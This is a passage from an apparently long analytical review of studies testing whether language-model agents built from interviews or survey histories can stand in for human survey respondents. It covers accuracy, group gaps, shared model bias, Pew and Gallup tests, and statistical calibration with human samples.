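Lower correlations are not always a good sign. Persona agents have the weakest correlations between questions of all the agents, but Park and colleagues attribute this to noise, since these agents are also the least accurate about individuals and reproduce the actual pattern of correlations poorly. The improvements also vary with the underlying model. On the older GPT-4o, demographic agents showed little variance compression to begin with, and adding interviews and survey answers closed less of the gap in mean bias and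 in the distance between distributions.

The study's most important limitation for the question of shared error is that it had no adviser. It measured how far the agents' averages were from the people's averages, but not whether another model would miss in the same direction. One would expect mean bias to fall, as it did from 0.31 to 0.16, whether the interviews had removed the link between the agents' errors and the adviser's or only weakened it.

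### Accuracy for different groups

An agent population could be accurate on average and still fail for the people a measure would affect most. Park and colleagues measured the gap in accuracy between the groups that the agents predicted best and worst. Across political ideologies, that gap on the survey questions was 7.9 percentage points for demographic agents and 5.2 for combined agents. Participants' own consistency also varied by 5.2 points between ideological groups, so the combined agents' gap is about as large as one would expect from that variation.

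Survey answers seem to account for most of the narrowing. Survey agents had a gap of 4.5 points, while interview agents had a gap of 6.9, which was not significantly different from the demographic agents' gap. The gaps by race ranged from 1.8 to 3.6 points across all types of agent. Only the interview agents' gap differed significantly from the demographic agents' gap, and it was 1.8 points wider. Gaps between men and women were close to zero for all types of agent.

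Combined agents also had smaller gaps by education (2.7 points against 6.9) and by income (2.6 against 3.7), but the gap between people who attend religious services more and less often grew from 2.7 points to 3.9. So richer personal information mostly evens out accuracy across groups, but a two-hour interview alone doesn't reliably do so. Someone checking advice about a measure that mainly affects one racial group would have reason to prefer agents that also have survey answers.

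### What trained models reveal about the source of the information

The agents described so far learn about a person only from the prompt. Park and colleagues compared them with models they trained on the same survey. The comparison helps separate what comes from the person and what comes from the model.

The researchers started with Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight language model, meaning that anyone can download its internal numbers and adjust them. They fine-tuned it (trained it a little further) on participants' answers to the target questions. To keep the test fair, they split the participants into five groups, trained the model on four and predicted the answers of the fifth, and repeated this until they had predictions for everyone. Each prediction therefore came from a model trained on other people's answers to the question, but never on the answer of the person being predicted.

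With interviews and survey answers in the prompt, the fine-tuned model scored 75.2 per cent, the best result in the study. When the researchers fine-tuned it with demographic attributes alone, it scored 62.2 per cent. Both versions had learned from hundreds of real answers to the same questions, so the 13-point difference can only come from what the prompts contained about each person. This is the study's clearest support for the interview view. It shows that familiarity with the survey helps little without personal information, so a general-purpose model's unfamiliarity with the survey is not enough to explain why demographic agents do badly.

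The same pattern appears in the distortions. For the six in the table, fine-tuning with rich information closed between 62 and 77 per cent of the gap, more than the combined agents on Opus 5.5 closed for any of them. Across all eight distortions in the study, the median share closed was 69 per cent with interviews and survey answers and 28 per cent with demographics alone.

Qwen3.5-27B also scored 69.0 per cent with the full personal information and no fine-tuning, so fine-tuning on other people's answers added about six points. That gain fits the view less well, because the personal information was the same before and after. Fine-tuning changed how the model related facts about a person to their answers. Before that, the model relied on relations from its general training, and some of them were evidently wrong.

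As a benchmark without a language model, the researchers used gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard statistical method that builds a long series of small yes-or-no rules, each designed to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The program learned from other participants' data to predict a participant's answer to a survey question from that person's demographics and answers to the other questions. It scored 72.6 per cent. It was not trained on public text such as books or websites, so the information behind its correct predictions came from the participants' answers.

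The trees' results can support either side of the argument. They confirm that a person's other answers predict a new one well, as defenders of anchored agents claim. But the trees also beat the survey agents, which had the most similar information, by about three points, and matched the combined agents, which had two hours of interview as well, so a reader might fairly ask what the language model adds.

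A prompted agent has the advantage that it can answer a question nobody else has answered. The trees, the fine-tuned model and the program that gives the most common answer all need other people's answers to the exact question. A prompted agent needs only the person's history and the wording of the question. It relies on the base model's general knowledge of how, for example, distrust of banks goes with support for a public savings scheme. So even if every fact in the prompt is new to the adviser, the agent infers an answer from those facts using the same kind of training that the adviser had. Park and colleagues' results show that better information about the person helps a great deal. Fine-tuning added six points, which shows that the inference is also a source of error.

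### Simile, CVS Health and Gallup

Much of the commercial interest in simulated people rests on the idea that basing each agent on a real person makes it trustworthy. CVS Health advertises agents that model "individuals, not averages". Its supplier is Simile, a Palo Alto company founded by three of the Stanford study's researchers, Joon Sung Park, Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein, and by Lainie Yallen, who came from other AI start-ups. Park is the chief executive.

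Simile came out of secrecy in February 2026 with $100 million from a funding round led by Index Ventures, Observer reported. In July it announced another $200 million at a valuation of $2 billion, according to *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star. In *The Simulation Company*, Simile claims "the first AI simulation of society", populated by agents based on real humans, and says that leading companies already use its product to rehearse earnings calls, model the outcome of lawsuits and test policy changes. According to Observer, Park has said that the system predicts about 80 per cent of the questions analysts ask in earnings calls.

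Simile claims an accuracy of 85 to 99 per cent, which its head of product says depends on the scenario and the population. IT Brew's *How CVS Health is dabbling in digital twin technology* (2026) quotes a CVS Health executive who puts it at 85 to 95 per cent compared with traditional research. The first figure comes from the seller and the second from a customer whose investment arm, CVS Health Ventures, owns part of the seller. It is also unclear what the figures measure. People repeat only about 80 per cent of their own answers to the General Social Survey when asked again, so a figure of 85 or more is unlikely to mean exact matches on questions like those. It may refer to how closely simulated totals match survey totals, rather than how often each agent gives the same answer as the person it simulates.

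The CVS agents also contain much less about each person than the agents in the Stanford study. CVS Health says in a white paper that it based them on 2.9 million consented responses from more than 400,000 participants, across over 200 behavioural scenarios, which is about seven responses per person. Unless a "response" means an entire questionnaire, we can infer little about such agents from the evidence on two-hour interviews. Seven answers may resemble a persona paragraph more than a transcript, and persona agents did no better than demographic ones.

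Simile charges more for panels with more agents, Park told the New York Times. A larger panel reduces random sampling error and lets a customer study small groups, but it doesn't correct an error that all the agents get from the same base model.

Several of the researchers declare financial interests in companies that use AI to simulate populations. Park, Liang and Bernstein cofounded Simile, and Robb Willer, a sociologist and coauthor, holds equity in it. Jonne Kamphorst cofounded Prior Foundry. They say they designed the study, collected the data and ran the initial analyses before either company existed, and made the revisions, which include the results on Claude Opus 5.5, afterwards. The researchers had registered their metrics and core analyses in advance, but not the survey agents, the combined agents, the fine-tuned models or the distortion measures. So the most impressive figures,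 including the 72.8 per cent and the whole table of distortions, come from analyses they chose later, when several of them had a stake in the outcome. This doesn't make the figures wrong, and the comparison between interview agents and demographic agents was part of the original plan. Its nine-point gap is nearly the same in the GPT-4o results.

Outside researchers can check some of this. Park and colleagues have published their code and aggregate results, and academics can apply for the participants' survey answers and the agents' predictions. But they cannot rebuild the interview agents and see whether the results match, because neither the interviews nor the agents are public.

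The paper also says that nobody has used or will use the interviews or the resulting agents commercially. But the Star reports that Simile built its initial model by interviewing 1,000 people for two hours each, which sounds much like the Stanford study. If both are correct, the company must have done a second set of interviews of about the same size and length.

Gallup, the polling company, is running a more independent test. In *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, Marlar and Ritter describe in-depth interviews with about 1,000 members of Gallup's American panel, beginning in autumn 2025. Gallup recruits this panel by random selection, whereas the Stanford participants had volunteered for online studies, so the panel is a better basis for statements about the whole population. Gallup uses Simile's method to build agents from the interviews and from ordinary survey answers, then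 compares the agents' answers with those of panel members.

The early findings are modest. For the questions tested, particularly those close to the interview topics, the spread of simulated answers was near enough to the human one "to warrant continued exploration". Marlar and Ritter give no figures. They say Gallup will not use simulated answers in its published population estimates or to replace asking people in its tracking research. Simile, meanwhile, advertises its platform based on the Gallup panel as "transparent, replicable, and empirically validated".

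Gallup and Simile are now developing agents for other topics. The remaining validation includes measuring how quickly accuracy falls as questions move away from what the interviews covered and as the world changes after the interviews.

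## The case that the agents stay close to the base model

Researchers at Columbia University have measured how well agents built from questionnaires answer questions far from those in their prompts. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, a 2025 preprint published in Science Advances in 2026, Tianyi Peng and 22 co-authors put new questions to the people surveyed for Twin-2K-500 and to their agents. Several of the co-authors, including Toubia, had created Twin-2K-500, so they were testing their own agents. The team found that an agent with a person's whole survey history in its prompt answered more like the bare base model than like the person.

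### Nineteen studies with new questions

The co-authors work in different parts of social science, and each wanted to know whether the agents would be useful in their own field. They designed 19 studies on subjects such as creativity, online privacy, fairness, luxury goods, news and jobs. Between April and June 2025, 1,784 of the original participants took part in at least one study, and many took part in several, for a combined sample of 13,506. The studies measure 164 outcomes, such as how willing someone is to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. Some studies reuse published designs, but others were new, so their results could not have been in the base model's training data.

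Peng and colleagues preregistered the outcomes and their basic measures of performance, but no hypotheses about how well the agents would do. They worked out how the agents go wrong only afterwards, so those findings deserve a little more caution than the main scores.

Each full-history agent's prompt contained the person's answers to about 500 earlier questions, roughly 128,000 characters of text. The prompt included the 88 questions that Toubia and colleagues had held out. The base model was OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For comparison, demographic agents received 14 attributes, including party, ideology, income and religion, and no-information agents received only the question.

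| What the agent receives | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| No agent, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic attributes | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full survey history | 0.748 | 0.197 |

As in Twin-2K-500, the accuracy score gives partial credit for near misses. The no-information agents achieve 88 per cent of the full-history agents' improvement over random answers. Adding the 14 attributes raises accuracy by about one percentage point. Adding the rest of the history raises it by another fifth of a point, which could easily be chance.

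The history does more for correlation, which the researchers calculated across people for each outcome. The full-history agents' average of 0.197 is clearly better than the demographic agents' 0.145, and the correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes. It is still weak. Squaring it gives the share of the differences between people that the agents' answers account for, about 4 per cent. Peng and colleagues compare it to the correlation between height and intelligence. (No-information agents score above zero only because some studies showed different people different versions of a question, and the version affected people and agents alike.)

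### Sorting people without matching them

Peng and colleagues use an example to explain why the history improves correlation but not accuracy. Two people with similar demographics rate how strongly they feel a lack of control over their lives, on a scale from 1 to 7. One answers 2 and the other 4. Demographic agents give 3 for both, so each is off by one point and the agents don't distinguish the two people. Full-history agents might give 3 and 5. Each is still off by one point, but the agents now put the two people in the right order.

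Something close to this happened with the real question about lack of control. The full histories raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. The researchers chose this unusually sharp case because it shows the difference clearly.

Agents that sort people correctly could help a government guess which residents will be more open to a road charge, but they would not necessarily help it estimate how many will accept one. That estimate depends on the level of the answers, and the agents' average answers in these studies differed from people's averages by about a third of a standard deviation.

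### A starting assumption that personal data shift too little

Peng and colleagues describe the problem in Bayesian terms. Bayesian reasoning starts with a belief, the prior, and uses evidence to revise it into a new belief, the posterior. Here the prior is the base model's expectation of how anyone would answer, and the evidence is the person's history. Suppose the base model's default answer to a question about hiring by algorithm is 5 out of 7, and the person would answer 2. If the agent answers 4, it has moved toward the person's answer, but not far enough.

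If the agents stay close to the base model, they should differ from one another less than people do, because they all start from the same default. Their answers did vary less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The researchers also converted every scale to run from 0 to 1 and measured how far the full-history agents' answers were from three other sets of answers.

| Distance from full-history agents to | Average |
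|---|---|
| Demographic agents | 0.132 |
| No-information agents | 0.175 |
| Their own people | 0.252 |

An agent that captures a person well should be closer to that person than to an agent given no information about them. These agents were closer to the no-information agents than to the people they represented, and closer still to the demographic agents. Peng and colleagues conclude that the agents rely heavily on demographic stereotypes and make little use of the other answers in their prompts.

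The narrow spread is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the spread could be narrow whether the model is neglecting useful information or has none to use. A weather forecaster who knew only the month should predict something near the monthly average every day, even though the weather itself varies much more. Likewise, an agent with little relevant information about a person should stay near the average.

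The distances have a similar weakness, because people are inconsistent. When Twin-2K-500 participants answered 88 questions twice, their two answers to the same question were about 0.18 apart on average. Those were different questions, but the result suggests that even an excellent agent's answers would differ somewhat from its person's. Two sets of answers from the same program don't have this human inconsistency, so they will tend to be closer together.

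The distances also suggest a fault that the Bayesian reading doesn't account for: agents often move away from the default without getting any closer to the person. The no-information agents' answers were on average 0.266 away from people's answers, and the histories moved the agents' answers by 0.175. If every move had gone straight towards the person without overshooting, the distance would have fallen to about 0.09. It fell only to 0.252. Some of the movement is random, because the model gives slightly different answers each time it runs, but much of the rest must have gone in the wrong direction or too far.

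To find out whether the histories or the model caused the difficulty, the researchers tried gradient-boosted decision trees, the same kind of statistical program Park and colleagues used as a benchmark. For the 106 outcomes with more than 650 respondents, they trained the trees on some people's histories and answers, then had the trees predict everyone else's answers. Even after training on 650 people, the trees' predictions had a correlation of less than 0.29 with the real answers. So most of the difficulty comes from the histories, which contain little information relevant to these outcomes, at least in a form this method can find.

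The agents look better in this comparison than in the headline scores. Without seeing anyone's answer to the question, they reached the same correlation as trees trained on about 180 people. Their accuracy only matched that of trees trained on about 75, so they are better at ranking people than at predicting each person's answer.

### Which people the agents fit, and which way they lean

The agents were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for people with moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. Peng and colleagues think it plausible that the training text represents these people better. They may also be easier to predict because they answer more consistently, which the accuracy scores don't adjust for.

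The agents' average answers also leaned in particular directions. Compared with the people they stood for, agents were

- more inclined to think that people are fair and can be trusted,
- more willing to pay taxes to improve healthcare for everyone,
- more favourable to government regulation of fees and surcharges,
- more accepting of algorithms in hiring, and
- less inclined to see targeted online advertising as an intrusion on their privacy.

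The researchers call these leanings "pro-human" and "pro-technology". When the two conflicted, the pro-technology leaning prevailed, and agents asked to judge how creative some ideas were rated ideas lower for coming from humans. Agents also gave more socially desirable answers, and their correlation with people was lower on questions that invited such answers and on political questions.

Peng and colleagues can't tell whether the leanings come from the training corpus, later training on human ratings, or the instructions developers add to every prompt. An adviser built on a similar model could share these leanings and overestimate how many people would accept a tax for healthcare.

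### Trying other models

Peng and colleagues tested whether better models would solve the problem. They ran the agents on GPT-5, DeepSeek and Google's Gemini models, up to Gemini 3 Pro, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the Twin-2K-500 data. They also tried Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama that other researchers had trained to predict human behaviour, but it did worse than GPT.

None of this helped much. The best results came from GPT-4.1 with its temperature set to zero, where correlation rose to 0.232 and accuracy to 0.752. Temperature controls how often a model picks something other than the most likely next word, so setting it to zero removes most of the random variation in the answers. A summary of each person about a tenth as long as the full history did about as well as the full history.

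These trials rule out a single outdated model as the cause of the poor results. They don't cover models released since, including Claude Opus 5.5, which Park and colleagues used to rerun their agents.

### The reply from the interview study

Park and colleagues ran similar tests on their own agents in the revised study. For 200 participants, they counted how often the participant's agent chose the same survey answer as a no-information agent, and how often it chose the same answer as the participant.

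| Agent | Same answer as the no-information agent | Same answer as the person |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic | 75% | 61% |
| Combined (interview and survey answers) | 64% | 73% |

The demographic agents sided with the default and the combined agents with the person, whose own retest agreement was 80 per cent.

Park and colleagues present the demographic agents' result as a replication of the mega-study and the combined agents' result as a reversal of it. The replication is looser than they suggest, because Peng and colleagues found the fault in agents with a full survey history, while Park and colleagues reproduced it only in agents with a handful of attributes. Park and colleagues have shown that agents built in another way and tested on other questions can avoid the fault, but they have not fixed the agents that failed in the mega-study.

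Most of the 64 per cent agreement with the default is legitimate, because many people really do give the answer that the base model would guess. Giving everybody the most common answer in the sample to each question is right 59.3 per cent of the time, and no other set of answers that is the same for everybody can do better. A perfect agent, which always gave its person's answer, would therefore agree with the no-information agent at most about 59 per cent of the time. Demographic agents exceed that by at least 16 points and combined agents by at least 5. The interviews and survey answers make the agents much less likely to fall back on the default, but some of that tendency remains.

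Park and colleagues also tested for stereotyping by checking whether an agent's answers agreed more often with its person or with that person's demographic agent. Persona agents, which have a short self-description in their prompts, agreed more often with the demographic agent, by 15.6 percentage points. Combined agents agreed more often with the person, by 3.6 points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.1 to 6.1), a much smaller margin than the one over the no-information agent. If the combined agents matched their people about 73 per cent of the time here too, they matched the demographic agents about 69 per cent of the time.

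The researchers also looked for a partisan lean on 92 survey questions whose answers tend to vary with ideology. Demographic agents were only 0.03 standard deviations too liberal, and combined agents only 0.01 too conservative. However, liberal errors on some questions cancel conservative errors on others in these figures, so they are compatible with the mean bias that remained in the combined agents' answers. The test also did not measure trust in technology, which was one of the main leanings in the mega-study and does not correspond closely to left and right.

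The revised study is more reassuring about differences between groups. The combined agents' gaps in accuracy by education and income were no larger than the gaps in people's own consistency, which were 3.5 points for education and 3.9 for income.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in so many ways that no single comparison between them can show which difference matters. But some possible explanations can be checked against results within one study or the other.

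The base model is probably not the main reason. Peng and colleagues changed their base model repeatedly and gained little. Park and colleagues found that interviews had nearly the same advantage over demographics on the much older GPT-4o as on Opus 5.5. A direct test would be to run the Twin-2K-500 agents on Opus 5.5 and score them on the 164 outcomes. Anyone could do this, since Peng and colleagues have published their data and code.

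The survey agents that Park and colleagues built did as well on the General Social Survey as their agents built from two-hour interviews. Questionnaires can therefore work as well as interviews, at least when the questionnaire and the question being predicted come from the same survey. Nobody in either study interviewed the Twin-2K-500 participants, so interviews might still do better than questionnaires on the mega-study's questions.

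The best-supported explanation is that the personal data was more relevant to the questions in the Stanford study. An agent predicting one attitude there is given the person's other attitudes. The interviews also state the answers to a few of the scored questions and give a basis for inferring the answers to about another four in ten. The Twin-2K-500 histories consist largely of personality scales and reasoning tests, while the new questions asked about things like news articles and hiring software. Decision trees did badly with these histories but did well with the General Social Survey answers, matching the combined agents. Since the trees contain no language model, this difference suggests that the data and the questions are responsible. The comparison isn't clean, because one study scored the trees by correlation and the other by exact matches.

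Each study contains further evidence. In the mega-study, agents did better on outcomes related to personality, which the histories cover at length. In the Stanford study, the combined agents lost their advantage in the economic games, where their average error was 0.29, compared with 0.27 for the demographic agents and 0.28 for a program that predicted the sample's average for everyone. The people, transcripts and model were the same as in the other tasks. Park and colleagues warn that interviews about fashion would not be worth collecting if the questions were about exercise.

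Familiarity could also matter because a base model may have learned from published General Social Survey results how answers to different questions are related. Peng and colleagues raise this concern about all tests that use well-known surveys. Neither study isolates the effect. To do so, researchers would have to write new attitude questions on the same subjects as the existing ones and see whether interview agents did worse on them.

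Finally, the studies measure closeness differently, and the choice of measure can reverse the result. Suppose the default answer to each of three questions is 4 on a 7-point scale. The person answers 7, 1 and 1, and the agent answers 7, 3 and 5. The agent's answers match the person's once and never match the default, but they are on average 2 points from the person's answers and only 1.67 from the default. The agent would therefore pass Park and colleagues' test, which counts exact matches, and fail Peng and colleagues' test, which measures distance. On yes-or-no questions, the two measures always lead to the same conclusion. The General Social Survey has many questions with few options, so the choice of measure probably explains only part of the disagreement. Recalculating one study's results with the other's measure would show how much it explains.

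### Pew's test on its own survey panel

The most substantial independent check so far is Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026). Pew, a non-partisan American polling organisation, compared simulated answers with real ones on nearly 300 questions from three surveys it ran between January and April 2026.

Pew's agents were based on individual histories as well as demographics. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), each agent represented one real member of its randomly selected panel. The prompt gave that person's demographic details, religious attendance, union membership and votes in 2022 and 2024. It also included 71 answers from a political survey the person had completed in 2025, on questions such as whether most people can be trusted and whether AI is good for society. GPT-5.1, in the role of a social scientist, also wrote observations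 about each person, much as GPT-4o did in the 2024 version of the Stanford study. Pew used no interviews. In the main test, the agents ran with reasoning set to low on Claude Opus 4.6, an older relative of the model in the revised Stanford study.

Pew took care to make the comparison fair. Each agent answered the questionnaire one question at a time, in the same order and language as its human counterpart, with access to its earlier answers. For the second and third surveys, Pew started the simulation the day after the real survey closed, so the model almost certainly had no access to the results.

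The simulated percentages differed from the real ones by 12 points on average, and by more than 15 points on about 28 per cent of the questions. The errors were larger for Republicans (16 points) than for Democrats (14), and larger for Black adults (15) than for white adults (12.5). Many of the errors exaggerated what is typical of a group, even though each agent was given 71 answers from the person it simulated. Ninety-seven per cent of simulated Hispanic adults were at least somewhat likely to follow the football World Cup, compared with 43 per cent of real ones. Similarly, 86 per cent of simulated Democrats thought billionaires were bad for the country, compared with 45 per cent of real ones.

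The agents did not preserve the variety of people's opinions either. In Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), 47 per cent of the questions had at least one answer that no agent chose, which never happened among the real respondents. All of the agents thought that China's influence in the world was growing, compared with 62 per cent of people. About one in nine Americans wanted abortion to be illegal in all cases, but no agent did. The agents were also too knowledgeable, as 98 per cent could pick out a right that the First Amendment guarantees, compared with 52 per cent of people.

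The agents also had trouble with current events. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) reports that approval of President Trump fell from 37 per cent in January to 34 per cent in April, while the agents put it at 46 per cent both times. They were nearly right about Democrats but put approval among Republicans at 88 per cent, compared with 69 per cent in the April survey. Presidential approval is a very familiar survey question, and the agents had each person's party, past votes and political opinions, so a familiar question and relevant personal data are not always enough. An agent built from last year's answers may give the usual Republican view even when some Republicans have changed their minds.

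The 12-point average does not show how much the personal answers helped, because it compares the agents only with people. The agents may still have often matched individuals, since Pew was scoring totals. Pew notes that researchers generally get more accurate totals by asking a model directly for a group's percentages than by simulating each member. It simulated individuals anyway to see where the errors came from. This is an argument against building agents for someone who needs only the total to check a policy adviser. However, asking directly returns the base model's own assumptions about the public, which the adviser may share.

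Pew Research Center's clearest evidence about the base model comes from *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026), which simulated the same 6,700 panel members on both Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1, using the January questionnaire. The average errors were similar, 11.4 points for Opus and 13.3 for GPT, but the two models produced different simulated publics.

| | People | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.1 |
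|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied with the way things are going in the country | 69% | 70% | 100% |
| Believe there are clear solutions to most big issues | 56% | 25% | 57% |
| 2024 Trump voters who approve of him very strongly | 65% | 46% | 88% |
| Abortion should be illegal in all or most cases | 39% | 37% | 53% |

GPT's answers tended toward the ends of a scale and Opus's toward the middle, whatever the subject. The two models did best on almost entirely different questions. Since the 6,700 people were the same for both models, these differences come from the models, and on many questions they are larger than the changes in opinion that pollsters usually try to detect.

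This result supports Peng and colleagues' view that the base model still largely determines the answers. It also offers some hope for checking an adviser, because comparing two models that err in different directions can reveal mistakes in both. But the two models sometimes erred in the same direction. Both put Trump's approval among his own voters at 97 per cent or more, when it was 84, and both predicted that nearly every American was worried about the price of petrol, when about a third were not.

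## The case that only fresh human answers can license a conclusion

Pew knew that its agents had overstated President Trump's approval because it had asked real people the same question. Someone checking an adviser's prediction about a new measure has only the agents' percentage and their record on other questions. Hullman and colleagues argue that such a record cannot support a firm conclusion. However closely an agent resembles the person it is based on, its answers are predictions with an unknown error, and researchers can measure that error only by asking people the same question.

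### Past resemblance and systematic bias

To justify using simulated people, researchers usually show that agents and people gave similar answers to one set of questions, then use the agents alone on related questions. Hullman and colleagues call this heuristic validation. For example, after finding that language models behave much like people in trust games, researchers proposed using the models to study human trust more broadly. Stanford HAI similarly suggested that agents with a score of 85 per cent might one day test climate policy. The alternative is statistical calibration, in which researchers ask a sample of people the new question and use their answers to correct the agents' error on it.

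Heuristic validation would be reasonable if the agents' errors were random, because random errors largely cancel in an average over many agents, but systematic errors don't cancel this way. Suppose 400 of 1,000 rural drivers and 500 of 1,000 city drivers would accept a road charge, a gap of 10 percentage points. The agents are wrong about only 100 people in each group, but their errors follow a stereotype, turning 100 rural acceptances into refusals and 100 city refusals into acceptances. The agents are 90 per cent accurate and get overall support exactly right, at 45 per cent, but they put the gap at 30 points instead of 10.

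Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration by Egami and colleagues in which a model's labels were 90 per cent accurate, but estimates from those labels were off by roughly 30 per cent. The estimates' 95 per cent confidence intervals, which should contain the true value 95 times in 100, contained it only about 40 times.

Agents could safely replace people if two conditions held. First, the model must not have seen the test questions in training. If it had, its score would overstate its ability on new questions. Developers of the largest models rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can seldom confirm this. Second, the agents' errors must not change the estimate the researcher needs. In the example, they left overall support unchanged but altered the gap between country and city. Confirming this second condition requires human answers to the same question, and a researcher who had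 enough of those would not need the agents.

By this reasoning, a two-hour interview does not solve the problem. Hullman and colleagues group rich personal prompts, including those of Park and colleagues and Toubia and colleagues, with other attempts to make a model's answers more human before analysis. Such attempts may reduce the error, but they do not show how much error remains on the next question.

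### The calibration formula

Calibration needs a large simulated population and a much smaller calibration sample of people who answer the new question themselves. For an average or a percentage, the calculation is:

estimate = agents' average over the whole simulated population + average of (human answer − agent's answer) over the calibration sample

Statisticians call the general method prediction-powered inference. Wei and Zhu (2026) point out in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* that when it estimates an average, it follows the logic of the difference estimator, long used in survey sampling.

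Suppose researchers have agents for 10,000 drivers, and 48 per cent of the agents answer yes when asked if they would give up their cars under a road charge. The researchers then pick 400 of the drivers at random and ask them the same question. Of these drivers, 42 per cent answer yes, compared with 50 per cent of their agents. The agents' figure is 8 points too high in this sample, so the researchers subtract 8 from 48 and estimate that 40 per cent of all 10,000 drivers would answer yes.

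The correction works even if the agents are badly biased. If the base model were more optimistic and raised both of the agents' percentages by another ten points, the first term would be 58, the correction would be −18, and the estimate would still be 40. The correction cancels bias from any source, including errors that the agents share with an AI adviser. If the adviser had predicted 60 per cent, its prediction would be only 12 points above the agents' original uncorrected figure of 48, but the full 20 points above the calibrated estimate.

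Calibration can therefore break the link between the population's error and the adviser's, even where anchoring only weakens it. But that independence comes from the 400 people. Their answers alone give 42 per cent, with a margin of error of about five points. That is enough to show that 60 per cent is wrong, and the agents can only make the estimate more precise.

The method also requires that the calibration sample and the simulated population represent the same people, and that the base model has not learned from the sample's answers. Even then, the estimate is right only on average over many possible samples, and any single sample can give a poor correction. In the experience of Hullman and colleagues, researchers do not always recognise this.

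### How much precision the agents add

Rearranging the formula shows what the agents contribute. Of the agents for the 400 sampled drivers, 50 per cent said yes, compared with 48 per cent of all the agents. This suggests that the sample happens to contain slightly too many willing drivers, so the formula subtracts two points from the human figure of 42.

That adjustment helps only if the agents can tell willing drivers from unwilling ones. If their answers have nothing to do with their own people's, the two-point difference is noise, and subtracting it makes the estimate worse. Newer versions of the method therefore apply only part of the adjustment:

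estimate = human average in the sample − weight × (agents' average in the sample − agents' average overall)

A weight of 1 gives the original formula, and a weight of 0 leaves the agents out. The best weight depends mainly on how strongly people's answers to that question correlate with their own agents' answers. The table shows how many people an ordinary survey would need to match the precision of 400 calibration answers combined with agents. It assumes a very large simulated population whose answers vary as much as people's do.

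| Correlation between agents and people | Original formula | With the best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 250 | 417 |
| 0.3 | 286 | 440 |
| 0.5 | 400 | 533 |
| 0.7 | 667 | 784 |
| 0.9 | 2,000 | 2,105 |

The last column is 400 divided by one minus the square of the correlation. Because the correlation is squared, a weak one adds little precision. At 0.197, the average correlation in the mega-study of the Twin-2K-500 agents, 400 human answers combined with the agents' answers would be as precise as about 416 human answers alone. With the original formula, any correlation below 0.5 makes the estimate less precise than using the human answers alone.

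In practice, combining human answers with predictions has brought only small gains. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas by Broska and colleagues that combined 10,000 human decisions with 100,000 predicted ones. The result was no more precise than 11,275 human decisions would have given. Another project, which used 100 human answers to correct predictions for two large surveys, gained up to 14 per cent. Wei and Zhu tested 83 questions from the General Social Survey and the National Health Interview Survey. Using predictions from conventional statistical models trained on survey data was equivalent to adding 7 to 12 per cent more respondents, and language models added less than that. These predictions used only the kind of background information that a census collects, so they provide little evidence about agents built from interviews.

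A 10 per cent gain could still matter to an organisation that pays for thousands of interviews. It matters less to someone checking a single prediction, because the human answers needed to measure the agents' error may already settle the question. For checking many predictions, *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) proposes a way to divide a fixed number of human answers among the questions before collecting any.

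### Whether personal histories can replace some of the people

Anchored agents ought to do better than this, because they have information about each person that a census lacks. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they do. It defines statistical substitutability as how much agents' predictions can reduce the number of human answers needed for a valid conclusion about a particular quantity, so an agent population can be substitutable for one question and not for another.

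Wang and colleagues used the published answers of the Twin-2K-500 agents to reconstruct 12 experiments on judgement. In each experiment, people saw one of two versions of a problem. Wang and colleagues compared the difference between the two groups' answers for people with the same difference for agents. They also measured whether the agents could predict which people would answer above or below their own group's average, because only this kind of information can substitute for missing respondents.

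How well the agents reproduced an experiment's overall effect often had little to do with how well they predicted individuals. One experiment tested whether people choose differently when the same options are described as gains or as losses. The human effect was 0.76 standard deviations and the agents' effect was 0.94, a fairly good match. But within the groups, the correlation between people and their agents was 0.003, so the agents' answers in this experiment carried essentially no information about individuals. The highest correlation in any experiment was 0.26, and in that experiment the agents' overall effect was in the wrong direction.

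Across the experiments, the median correlation was 0.028, and ten of the 12 were below 0.10 or could not be calculated. Even with unlimited agents, the highest correlation could reduce the variance of the estimate by at most 6.7 per cent.

Wang and colleagues then simulated studies that had fallen short of their planned number of participants. If a study has 90 per cent of its planned participants, the agents need a correlation of at least 0.316 (the square root of 0.1) to make up for the missing tenth. None of the experiments reached that correlation in the full data. In 500 random trials of each experiment at its actual size, the agents never made up the shortfall. They also failed in every trial with 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the participants.

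In a smaller design, with 114 people out of a planned 128, the agents succeeded in 17.8 per cent of trials for the best experiment. Success required a correlation of about 0.33, well above the 0.26 in the full data, so the agents succeeded only in samples where the correlation was high by chance.

The results may have been weak because the personal histories were a poor match for the experiments. Wang and colleagues therefore tried a 2020 study by Moore-Berg and colleagues of how far American Democrats and Republicans overestimate each other's hostility. This was an easier case because a person's party bears directly on the answer. The best of six models, GPT-5.4, reached an average correlation of 0.222. The largest reduction in variance for any model was 6.9 per cent, even with the weight set from the complete data. When the researchers estimated the weight from a small sample, using the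 agents often made the result less precise.

More personal detail did not reliably help. Before any correction, using a written summary of each person instead of party alone moved GPT-5.4's estimates closer to the original study's human figures but moved Qwen3.8-27B's further away. Human answers corrected large errors in the averages. GPT-4.1-mini's estimates started 47 points from the human figures, and a correction with 500 human answers brought them within 3.5 points. The correction removed the bias but gave the agents no new information about which people hold which views.

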